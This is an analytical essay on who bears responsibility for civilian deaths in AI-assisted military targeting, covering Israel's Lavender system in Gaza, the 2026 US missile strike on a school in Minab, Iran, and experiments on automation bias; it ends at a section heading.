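In a reply published in the Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israeli military (IDF) called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. In a longer explanation (IDF, 2024; last updated in October 2026), it says that Lavender is not a list of people eligible for attack. Under its rules, an analyst must identify each target independently, an intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike after weighing the expected civilian harm from that particular attack.

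Part of this is hard to reconcile with officers' earlier public statements. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. That is a prediction in any ordinary sense, although he may have been describing a different program. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military said it used AI to select many of its targets in real time.

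However, Kingsley's investigation is closer to the military's account of what Lavender is. Sixteen soldiers and officials told The New York Times about databases, including Lavender, that list the phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants. The newspaper partly confirms the earlier story about how officers used Lavender. Three officers said that some units counted a man as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him. In other units, officers had to overhear him talking about his role in Hamas's armed wing. The military replied that relying on Lavender alone was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so.

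The six officers may therefore have accurately described their own units but not the whole army. Whether Lavender is a scoring program or a database also matters less than those arguing over it suggest. If officers treat an entry on the list as proof, a civilian listed there is in the same danger however his name was added.

The six sources were anonymous, and Fortune (2024) cautioned that their accounts could not be verified. The New York Times's partial confirmation carries weight because the newspaper relied on more than 100 interviews and dozens of military records. A 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, *NAZA* (a Hebrew military acronym for civilian casualties), has more witnesses but adds less independent support. *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival* (Bahr, 2026) reports that the film presents 24 disguised military insiders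 and builds on Abraham's earlier reporting.

The army rejected the film's testimony. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA's allegation of a system*, objects that the witnesses saw only part of the targeting chain, and that intelligence and casualty estimates informed the decisions but were not the decisions themselves. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan had similarly described Lavender and the Gospel as a very preliminary step, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). They say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then review the results in a "target room".

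This warning about the evidence is fair, because an officer who passes on a name cannot know everything the commander weighed. But a later review corrects a mistaken identity only if someone checks again who the man is. If the target room receives a report of one militant at home with nine relatives, the lawyer will weigh nine civilian lives against the value of killing a militant. If the man is actually a civilian who bought a militant's old phone, the strike would kill ten civilians for no military advantage, even if the lawyer's reasoning is faultless.

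### What 10 percent and 20 seconds prove

At an error rate of ten percent, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would be marked in error. Unlike the "99 per cent" in the example of the town with rocket stores, this rate applies directly to the list, because the Israeli analysts sampled people whom Lavender had already marked.

The number is still uncertain. If the analysts checked 300 people, chance alone could put the true figure between about 2,400 and 5,000. Lowering the threshold would also have made the list less accurate, because it adds people the program rated as less likely to be militants. Suppose the original threshold produced 20,000 names, 10 percent of them wrong, and a lower one added 17,000 more, 30 percent of them wrong. The list would then contain 7,100 wrong names, almost one in five, but a sample taken before the change would show an error rate of only about 10 percent.

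The result also depends on what the analysts counted as correct. They checked for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed many civilians. A source who had worked with the data science team said the team trained Lavender partly on employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the analysts used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

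Nobody can turn the error rate into a death toll without knowing which listed men the air force attacked. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so the error rate does not mean that it killed 3,700 people by mistake. The officers also disagree about how long the army went on bombing junior militants at home. One said it did this only in the first week or two of the war, then stopped to save bombs. But by other accounts, the army authorised wholesale use of Lavender only after about two weeks and expanded the lists after that.

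If the officers' account is right, the army knew that Lavender had an error rate of about 10 percent and accepted it. That rate does not show that the program was worse than human analysts, who might have made more mistakes. B. trusted the statistics more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", which is a serious argument. To test it, the army would have had to give analysts the same cases and compare their error rate with Lavender's.

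At 20 seconds each, 1,000 approvals take just over five and a half hours, so one officer could approve 1,000 people for bombing in a single shift. All 37,000 would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. But the 20 seconds is one officer's estimate for one step, and somebody still had to consider civilian casualties before the strike. A short approval can also be reasonable when a colleague has already spent days on the evidence, but according to the officers nobody had done that here, which makes the speed alarming.

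B. said the most common error arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check would miss this error because twenty seconds is enough to hear whether a voice is male, but not to identify the speaker.

The shortage of time was partly the army's choice. Fifty approvals at 20 seconds each take 17 minutes. At ten minutes each, they would have taken more than eight hours, and the army would have needed more officers or a shorter list. Another officer defended not making that effort, saying that for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

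### Three decisions by different people

The choice of threshold is the least visible decision. In his lecture, the head of the AI centre said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold," and B. also said "we" when he described lowering it. Neither said who set it. B. described superiors shouting for more targets, and five officers told The New York Times that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number each day. Whoever lowered the threshold was deciding to put more civilians on the list, although it may have looked like a technical adjustment on a screen.

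The limit on civilian deaths is much easier to trace. The order of 7 October let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. Another order, issued at 10:50 p.m. the next day, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The leadership removed that cap two days later. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. The New York Times verified the orders with officers who knew their content.

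According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, the military says such a limit never amounts to automatic approval. It should not, because an officer allowed to risk 20 lives must still ask whether the particular target justifies risking any. But the +972 officers said nobody made that judgment for junior militants, and one of them, A., said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

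Officers such as B. approved the names, and sometimes they made broader decisions. One source said he added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system "totally of my own accord" when the number of attacks fell. Looking back, he thought it was a serious decision, and said such decisions were not made at high levels.

### Whether responsibility disappears or moves up

Sparrow's argument depends on a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict or control. According to the officers, the army had measured how often Lavender was wrong and could stop using it at any time. The people who authorised it might not have known which men it would wrongly mark, but they knew there would be many, so they are responsible at least for taking that risk.

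Under Simpson and Müller's standard, Lavender's 10 percent error rate could be an acceptable tolerance level only if the risk to civilians were as low as is technologically feasible. Some Israeli units insisted on hearing a man talk about his part in Hamas's armed wing before they treated him as a militant, so a better check was available, though it took longer.

Most of the civilian deaths may have come from strikes on men whom Lavender had identified correctly. Officer A. gave the example of one Hamas member at home with ten civilians. If 100 such strikes killed everyone in each house, and Lavender had wrongly marked ten of the 100 men, the strikes would kill 1,010 civilians: the ten men and 1,000 other people. A perfect program would have prevented ten of the strikes and saved 110 of those lives. The other 900 civilians would still have died, because somebody had decided that killing a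 junior militant was worth ten civilian lives.

Responsibility therefore moves up to the people who set the policy. A source in the earlier investigation of the Gospel took the same view, saying that when a strike on a home kills a three-year-old girl, it is because someone in the army decided that her death was acceptable in order to hit the target. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch likewise told +972 Magazine that how the military uses these systems is a matter of "human decisions".

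Ben Daniel gives the software a larger role. He argues that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start, but that without AI the army could not have found enough targets to carry it out on this scale. He cites a report that, two days into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets instead of 5,000. Halevi replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu said he did not care about targets.

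If the report is accurate, Netanyahu was pressing the army to ignore a limit that its own procedures had created. The report does not show that he knew about Lavender or its error rate. But Ben Daniel is right that the software mattered. An order to bomb junior militants at home has little effect if nobody knows who they are, and Lavender gave the army tens of thousands of names. Those who wrote the order and those who supplied the names both contributed to the result.

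A decision can still pass through several levels without anyone taking responsibility for it. The head of the AI centre said that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions", but the officers who were supposed to take them said the army had asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order. The engineers could rely on the officers to check, and the officers could rely on the sample to show that checking was unnecessary, so nobody examined the evidence against each individual man. Whoever approved that arrangement should be held responsible for it.

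If the military's version is right and its rules always required an independent check, the analysts who skipped it broke the rules, and their superiors failed to notice or stop them. An inquiry would have to compare the written directives with what officers told their subordinates. Someone is responsible for the deaths under either version, but if commanders told the analysts to skip the check, blaming only the analysts would make them a moral crumple zone.

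Holding commanders responsible does not excuse the officers below them. B. knew about the error rate and knew that his own check could not catch the most common mistake. How much blame he deserves depends on what would have happened if he had refused. The man who added 1,200 people has less of an excuse, because nobody had ordered him to.

### The four questions

According to the military, the operational commander decides whether to approve each strike. The order setting the limits on civilian deaths is known, as is when it was given. For the wholesale use of Lavender, +972 Magazine reports only that "the army" authorised it, which does not identify who made the decision.

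Officers could have checked much more than they usually did, about both the target and the civilians. Some hacked a target's phone to hear who was near him, or traced the phones of the building's other residents, which could take over an hour. For most junior targets, officers used a rough model instead. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, estimated from phone use how many residents had left each one, and assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood.

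On 16 November 2023 the air force hit a house on the edge of Gaza City where 52 members of the Malaka family were sheltering. Most of the neighbourhood had fled, so the model would have estimated that only a handful of people were inside. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel, so the strike may not have involved Lavender or a mistaken identity. That month, American special operations officers began repeatedly warning the Israelis that the model was inaccurate. Anyone who kept using it unchanged after those warnings cannot claim that its errors were unforeseeable.

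If Lavender works as the officers described, it could have recorded a score, a threshold and a date for every man it marked. Those records would help investigators reconstruct the decisions, and they would be more detailed than most card indexes. Only the military could say whether it kept them. Eleven officers told The New York Times that reviews after a strike rarely tried to count the dead civilians. Without those counts, the military could not check its estimates or correct the model.

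By December 2024, the military was known to have dismissed two officers over the air campaign, both for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers. A panel appointed by the chief of staff was investigating hundreds of other strikes, and no one had been charged. Hazem Malaka, who lost his pregnant wife, his son and his daughter, said that as far as he knew, their bodies were still under the house.

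## The strike on the Minab school, 2026

After strikes in Gaza, the Israeli military seldom tried to count the civilians it had killed. In the Iranian city of Minab, researchers have identified by name 157 people who died when American missiles hit an elementary school on 28 February 2026, but the public does not know who approved the building as a target or how far that person relied on software.

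### The morning of 28 February

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran that day, a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The Associated Press reconstructed the morning's events in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40. Staff at the Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran, decided to send the children home and called their parents.

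Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, quotes a teacher who was in the yard with her preschoolers at about 11:16 when a missile hit the school steps. A second missile hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said it struck the place where the principal had taken a group of pupils for safety.

The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people for a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, under the title *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. Eight munitions experts reviewed a video for the Post and thought it showed a Tomahawk missile hitting a building near the school. The U.S. Navy fires Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel has any.

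A Tomahawk is an uncrewed cruise missile that flies to preset coordinates, so there was no crew over Minab who might have seen children in the yard and held fire. The gunship crew at Kunduz had 68 minutes to notice their mistake. At Minab, the best opportunities to catch the error came earlier, while staff compiled and checked the target list.

Iran's figures for the dead have varied. In late March, when the UN Human Rights Council debated the strike, Tehran put the toll at more than 175, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported. State media had also given a figure of 168, in some reports for all the dead and in others for the children alone. On 9 April the county prosecutor announced a final count of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars compared dozens of sources, reconstructed family trees and identified at least 157 people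 by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under.

The lower figures are more reliable. Early counts were bound to be rough, because at first nobody could identify about 40 percent of the bodies, and the prosecutor had no obvious reason to understate the toll. By then the higher number had become a symbol, and Iran's footballers still wore "#168" pins when they arrived at the World Cup that summer. Shajarah Tayyebeh taught boys and girls on separate floors, though many reports call it a girls' school. By the prosecutor's count, 73 of the dead pupils were boys and 47 were girls.

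### What Maven and Claude do

The argument about AI centres on the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that merges intelligence from many sources and ranks possible targets. Palantir built it on Gotham, its older product for police forces and companies, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The Washington Post's sources said Maven suggested targets and gave their precise coordinates while the military was preparing for the war with Iran.

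Claude, a large language model from the American company Anthropic, runs inside Maven. Albergotti describes a modest role for it, scanning documents quickly and summarising the relevant ones. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a much larger one, reporting that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. Maven as a whole may have proposed the targets, with Claude supplying summaries to the people who looked at them.

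Even summarizing intelligence could matter a great deal, because an officer who reads a summary instead of a target folder won't see what the summary leaves out. The most important fact about the Minab site was the age of the evidence. Nobody has published a summary of that site or shown that Claude ever wrote one. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to The Washington Post. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon at the time over limits on Claude's use.

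American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, or one every 86 seconds, and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, called this nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. By 11 March the total was 5,500.

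The rate of one target every 86 seconds is a poor guide to how long anyone had to consider the school. It was a fixed building on a list that staff had drawn up before the war, and the missiles hit it within about two hours of the first bombs on Tehran. The United States had been preparing plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades. At one hour per target, 125 analysts could have reviewed the 1,000 targets hit on the first day in a single eight-hour shift. The full list was longer, but the Israeli military says the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. Any shortage of time at that stage resulted from how the planners used it and when their leaders chose to start the war.

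Cooper said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI tools could reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. Both statements may be true of Minab. A person who approves an entry in seconds still makes the final decision, but relies on what others put in the file earlier.

### Maven's earlier record

The known figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has improved a good deal since then. The figures also measure how well Maven identifies objects, while the mistake at Minab was about who was using a building. No published account blames a program for misreading the building's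 shape.

Accuracy in a test also does not show what happens to civilians once an armed force adopts the software. Airwars tried to find out in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of Maven's first years that it published with The Intercept in November. Shabibi takes the starting point from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, according to which the American military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by its special forces. Engineers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI, and finds no evidence that AI reduced it.

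The study cannot establish that Maven caused the increase. The number of American strikes aided by Maven's algorithms is still classified, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without the software. More frequent attacks or looser rules over the same period could also have raised the toll. Somalia may also be unusual, since Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, told Manson that it was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time. The finding still challenges the claim that image recognition makes strikes safer, and the military has not released its records that could test that claim.

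Shabibi also describes a case in which Maven's role stayed hidden for seven years. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Manson's book revealed in 2026 that software had picked out the vehicle. Until then, outside investigators had no reason to ask who had trained the model or how often it was wrong.

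### How the school stayed on the target list

The error at Minab began with a building that had changed its use. The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which shows that a wall was built between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. The school also had separate entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. An entry that described the building as part of the base had therefore been out of date for about a decade.

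The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the American database of potential targets and gives each site a number, and one agency is responsible for updating the information under each number. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for this entry was probably either the DIA itself or Central Command's intelligence staff. The person also thought the volume of data could have overwhelmed the analysts. If neither office is sure that the duty was its own, the fault predates the war, and an inquiry should look for whoever left the responsibility unclear.

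The database made neglect easy. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. An automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing problems. During the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

One analyst noticed the change at Minab and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not connected to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times and left its entry unchanged. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Revalidation that only confirms the existing entry is worse than no revalidation, because it makes old evidence look recent.

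The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least two years after the wall, the separate entrances and the play area were in place, so its age cannot be the whole explanation. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers had little reason to doubt the site unless they compared new images with older ones. The analyst who made the note shows that someone who looked for a change could find it.

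The next opportunity came shortly before the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the platform staff use to develop targets contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the opening of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike.

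If those sources are right, this is the most serious failure in the chain. Nobody had told the analyst in the warehouse example that her photograph was old, whereas these commanders were warned that the data was old and went ahead. They did not know that there was a school at this site, but they could expect some of the entries to be wrong. If one old entry in a hundred had become civilian, a list of 1,000 would contain ten such sites. A commander who approves that list without checking is responsible for the risk, just as the Israeli officers who accepted Lavender's error rate were. However, the sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not published a list of the alerts or of the people who saw them.

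It is also unclear how much checking took place apart from the alerts. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that review may not have included vetting, the step that tests the underlying intelligence. The Decoder reports that vetting is optional under American doctrine and that nobody has said whether staff did it. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. According to Albergotti, human reviewers normally recheck the targets in the final 24 to 48 hours and can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images if something looks odd. It is not known whether anybody asked for one at Minab.

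A current no-strike list might have revealed the error independently. After taking office, Hegseth cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon had set up in late 2022 at the direction of Congress. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the list, which people in the Pentagon already knew was out of date. A former official called the bombing a natural result of such decisions. The dates only partly support this view. The analyst noted the change three years before the office existed, so others had been missing the school long before the cuts, though the cuts did remove some of the people who might still have found it.

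A three-star commander usually approves a target after legal advisers have reviewed the file, though approval for sensitive sites can come from someone more senior. It is not public who approved this target or how the building was listed in the file. One person told The Washington Post that it was listed as a factory and was an approved target, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. A lawyer who reads "factory" or "naval facility" will ask how many workers or sailors a missile might kill, but has no reason to ask about children.

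### Two accounts of the part AI played

Albergotti's article of 18 March blames people. Its sources, former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign, said that analysts had failed to recognise the changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because an internet search or a scan of Iranian business listings would have found the school.

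On this account, the opacity came from missing data history, which kept the people who relied on the entry from seeing that its basis had disappeared. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also attributes the strike to faulty historical data, and adds that commanders and analysts remain accountable despite automation.

However, much of what Albergotti's sources describe is how the military would normally choose and review a site of this kind, not how it handled this one. Other reporting is more consistent with a role for software. According to Middle East Eye, The New York Times found that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data, whereas The Washington Post's sources said that Maven issued coordinates for the targets it suggested. Both accounts may be correct if Maven passed on what officers had entered.

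A second account appeared in September, when Bloomberg reported that an internal Pentagon review blamed old intelligence, a failure to update satellite images in time and excessive trust in AI, according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). Bloomberg gave much the same list in October, as relayed by Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon's investigators had interviewed service members who took part in the strike, so their conclusion should outweigh the general knowledge of former officials. But the review remains unpublished, and the phrase "overreliance on AI" does not identify the program, the step or the people who relied on it.

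The phrase could mean that Maven gave the site a high priority and staff accepted this without asking why. In that case the model's opacity matters, and an investigator would have to find out how Maven ranked the site. It could also mean that a summary omitted the date of the imagery, or that officers assumed a system with so much incoming data must have checked the building, when it had only repeated an old entry. An investigator could discover that without looking inside a neural network, because the evidence was in the file, which the officers did not open.

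The two accounts are therefore compatible. Analysts could have left a false entry in the database, and Maven could have made it more convincing by showing it on the same screen and in the same form as fresh intelligence. Overreliance is also a human error, so the September account moves the blame from one group of people to another rather than to a machine. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups the strike with Kunduz and with a 2021 drone attack that killed ten civilians in Kabul. The failures to recognise civilians in those earlier cases happened without a language model.

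Maven's role in the deaths depends partly on whether the school would have been a first-day target without it. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. But planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and another source did not know whether the school was one of them. If the school had been on the approved list for years, Maven at most failed to catch an old mistake. If Maven brought an old database entry forward in those last weeks, because the military wanted more targets than its analysts could vet, the software helped to cause the deaths even though it did not create the false information. The Pentagon presumably knows when the building was added to the list, and that date would largely settle the question.

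### The investigation and the official position

American analysts usually assess a strike in three stages. In the first two, they answer basic questions such as whether the missile hit the intended target. In the third, usually at the Defense Intelligence Agency, they review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, found that analysts had finished the first two stages within a week and that the results pointed to American responsibility. Nobody had ordered the third stage by early July.

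A U.S. official told Cohen that a separate formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Cohen's sources replied that the two could have run at the same time, and one of them said the Pentagon was "in damage control". In 2025 a third-stage assessment of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. The administration later fired the DIA director, General Jeffrey Kruse. The sources can only infer a motive from this, but the episode would make intelligence officers hesitate to volunteer an unwelcome review.

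A general from outside Central Command, whom the Pentagon has not named, led the formal investigation and submitted a report in April. Central Command then held on to it, officially because the failures went back years and involved several layers, which needed more examination. That is plausible, given the history of the database entry, but Central Command ran the campaign and reviewed its targets, so it is judging a report on its own work. It also let only a handful of officers see the interviews, although other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have learned from them.

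Members of Congress have pressed for answers since March, when more than 120 Democrats wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in the war. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a new round of demands in July, and some two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account that month. The Republican senator Mike Rounds also said that Congress had not received enough information. Kaine's letter of 24 July asked most closely about the chain from command to killing. Its seven questions, due for answer by 14 August, included how an analyst can formally report doubts about a target, what review must follow, and who still had to sign off on the report.

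According to Crust News, Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the Kabul attack and gave details in less than a month.

The administration's statements about responsibility have been inconsistent. In March Trump said that Iran had hit the school. By June he was saying "Mistakes are made", and soon afterwards "I don't think it was us". In July he told Fox News that an error based on old intelligence was possible, but doubted that there could ever be a conclusive report. Cooper has testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, which acknowledges that American forces were striking there at the time, but not that they killed the children. The military had not officially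 accepted responsibility by late September. That month a UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and the State Department said the mission's report was not credible.

### Changes to Maven

The military has meanwhile changed its procedures as if it accepted much of the criticism. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter rules for updating target information before a strike.

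These changes address the failure that Albergotti described. A program that compares targets with online maps and business listings could have found the school in seconds, and it can check every entry, which no team of analysts could do by hand. Using more AI in this way can be reconciled with the finding of overreliance on AI, because the program raises doubts for people to think through instead of proposing targets and leaving them less to think about.

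Two weaknesses remain. Maven cannot correct the authoritative database, so the false entry stays there for anyone who uses the data in another system or a later war. And if CNN's sources are right, the military already had alerts and commanders bypassed them. People soon stop noticing an alert that appears beside hundreds of targets. It would be harder to ignore if the software blocked approval until a named officer had checked the site or recorded a reason for going ahead. Investigators could also use that record to see who had made the choice.

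Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, has consistently held people responsible. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and described targeting as a career that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill targeting posts. Better software does not replace them, because someone still has to decide what to do about each item it flags.

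### Tracing the decision from outside

The public knows even less about who made the decisions behind the Minab strike than it does for Kunduz, where the military at least described each person's role. Central Command conducted the campaign and a senior officer presumably approved the target, but the officer's name and rank and the date of approval are not public. Neither are the names of those who revalidated the site and those who bypassed the alerts. Israel says it had no part in the strike, although many of the locations on the two countries' target lists came from Israeli intelligence.

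The people in the chain could have checked a great deal, because the target was a fixed building, evidence of its use was on the internet, and the military had years to look. Unlike the Patriot crew of 2003, the officers behind the Minab strike cannot claim that they lacked time or information. An individual analyst with thousands of entries to maintain may have a good excuse. If CNN's account is correct, the commanders who bypassed the warnings have a much weaker one. Those who left two intelligence tools unconnected to the target database had the most time to act.

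Investigators inside the Pentagon can apparently reconstruct most of the decision. One of CNN's sources said officials knew "within days" how the mistake had happened. The analyst's 2019 note survives, and the alerts, reviews and approval should all have left records. Secrecy keeps the families and Congress from seeing the chain, and Hegseth could end much of it by releasing an unclassified version of the report. AI's role is the least certain part, because an outsider would need to know what Maven and Claude displayed to each officer, and nobody has said whether the system saved what it displayed.

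Nobody has been publicly held accountable for the deaths. The military has rewritten software and procedures, which may save lives in later strikes. But four and a half months after the strike, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) noted in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that the Defense Department had issued no official statement. By contrast, seven months after the Kunduz strike, the military had apologised, disciplined 16 people and published an investigation.

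## Experiments on people who approve a machine's targets

Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans would always make the final decisions in the Iran campaign means little if those humans approve whatever the software proposes. An approval is a real decision only if the person giving it would refuse bad recommendations reasonably often. Records of actual strikes rarely show whether they would, because nobody knows at the time which recommendations are bad. Researchers can measure this in experiments, where they choose the errors themselves.

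### A robot that answered at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 undergraduates played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, a student saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemy or civilian. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which it had carried. A humanoid robot, either physically present or projected on a wall, gave its own classification. The student could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. To make the students take the task seriously, the researchers had first shown them pictures of children and of drone strike damage.

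The robot could not process the photographs, and it disagreed with the student in half the rounds, whether or not the student was right. When it disagreed, students reversed their identification 58 percent of the time. Their first answers had been right in 72 percent of rounds, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 54 percent. In a second experiment, with 423 American adults online, participants reversed their identification in 67 percent of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent, which is worse than chance.

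The robot's humanlike appearance hardly mattered. When a plain machine displayed its verdict in a text box, which is closer to what a targeting officer sees, people still changed their answers in 65 percent of disagreements.

The participants had only their memory to go on, because the marked photographs had gone, so these numbers don't show people ignoring evidence in front of them. Their confidence in the answers they later reversed averaged about 50 out of 100. People in the second experiment also thought the robot was better at the task than they were, and it is sensible to defer to a competent partner when you are guessing. They were wrong about the robot's competence, but they had little chance to find out, because nobody told them after a round who had been right. Officers in Gaza were in a similar position if, as some of them said, reviews after a strike rarely tried to count the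 civilians killed.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that trained personnel might behave differently. They also had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have deferred just as often to a confident stranger. Participants were less willing to abandon the answer "civilian" than the answer "enemy", which is mildly reassuring.

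### Knowledge of AI and military training

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. An AI or a human analyst then offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training.

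People who knew least about AI switched in 20 percent of the rounds in which an AI advised them, compared with 25 percent for people with a middling background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The differences are modest, and few people were near the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Some of the advice was good, so a switch was not necessarily an error.

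Many participants needed good advice. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. An army would not protect anyone by removing the software and leaving people like these to decide alone.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or under and had been to university. The comparison covered rounds in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 18 percent for the public and 8 percent for the cadets. The cadets also switched almost twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in training, while the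 description made little difference to the public sample.

This is the best evidence so far that military education reduces automation bias, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of education. The cadets came from one selective American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also took part three years later, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They had not yet commanded anyone or approved a strike.

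Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 percent figure is probably much too high, because they count any unchanged answer after correct advice as a rejection, even if the cadet's first answer was already right. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, so there should have been about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The comparison covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start.

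Rejecting a machine's correct advice can kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

### Serving soldiers and a replica of a real system

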